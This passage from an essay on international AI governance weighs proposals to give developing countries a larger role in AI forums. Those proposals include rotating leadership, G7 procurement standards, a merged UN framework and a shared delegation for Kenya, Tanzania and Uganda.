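Okolo and Raji make seven proposals. Governments should build their own policy expertise through university research centres, fellowships and local think tanks, and set up regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. They should create funds that pay for travel to meetings, research and putting rules into practice. In international forums, they should press for rotating leadership and for regional working groups with real decision-making power. They should help write technical standards from the start, including standards for places with poor internet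 connections. Okolo and Raji also propose regular knowledge sharing, such as mentoring and materials in several languages, and independent bodies to measure how inclusive each initiative is.

Rotating leadership is the most promising of these because it would give developing countries the drafting role that India had in New Delhi. It is also the hardest to achieve, since it would require concessions from the G7 and the United States, whereas regional hubs can be set up without anyone's permission.

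Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, who work in nine countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, wrote *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* for Think7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7. They warn that AI governance is spreading across overlapping forums, which produces inconsistent standards and "institutional fatigue", and they urge the G7 to support the UN's panel and dialogue rather than duplicate them. They also want the G7 to treat countries in the Global South as active partners, with investment, knowledge transfer and links to AI laboratories, and to put more public money into lighter open models, including ones in local languages.

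Two of Bioni and colleagues' recommendations are directly relevant to countries that import AI. The first is enforceable guarantees of lasting access to AI, including continuity clauses. Such a clause might have protected a foreign hospital in June, but Bioni and colleagues address the G7 and don't say whether Kenya could rely on one. The second is a common set of minimum requirements for AI that governments buy, covering transparency, auditing, and the ability to move data and connect systems. They want the G7 to set these at a level that developing economies can also meet. A developer that had met the G7's requirements would find it hard to tell a Senegalese ministry that they were too difficult, and Senegal would not have to negotiate them alone.

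They also suggest strengthening the Hiroshima process with common risk indicators, peer review and wider participation. Peer review would improve on reports that nobody checks, but it would add to the meetings they complain about. Their proposed G7 visa for AI researchers could draw more specialists out of the countries that need testers, unless the researchers go home afterwards. The short-term exchanges they also propose would carry less of that risk.

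Others want to merge or share what exists. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes bringing scattered initiatives into a single framework, with annexes that governments can negotiate separately. One of the framework's three parts would set up shared scientific capacity and a common way of evaluating frontier models. Merging would save Kenya many of its 124 days of meetings, but it would need the agreement of the United States and China, and the United States is unlikely to fold its own initiatives into a UN text. Third World Network reports that civil society groups asked the Global Dialogue for a global public computing facility, in which a central hub would link research centres that scientists from developing countries could use. Such a facility could also store test questions in local languages, at very little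 cost compared with the machines.

Neighbouring countries could reduce the staff time they spend on forums without waiting for any of these reforms. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda each sent two officials to nine meetings, they would use 372 person-days a year. One shared delegation of two would use 124, plus some time for agreeing a common position. This would free up to 248 person-days for testing the Swahili chatbots that all three countries import. Each government would still have to cast its own vote at the UN, and they would not always agree.
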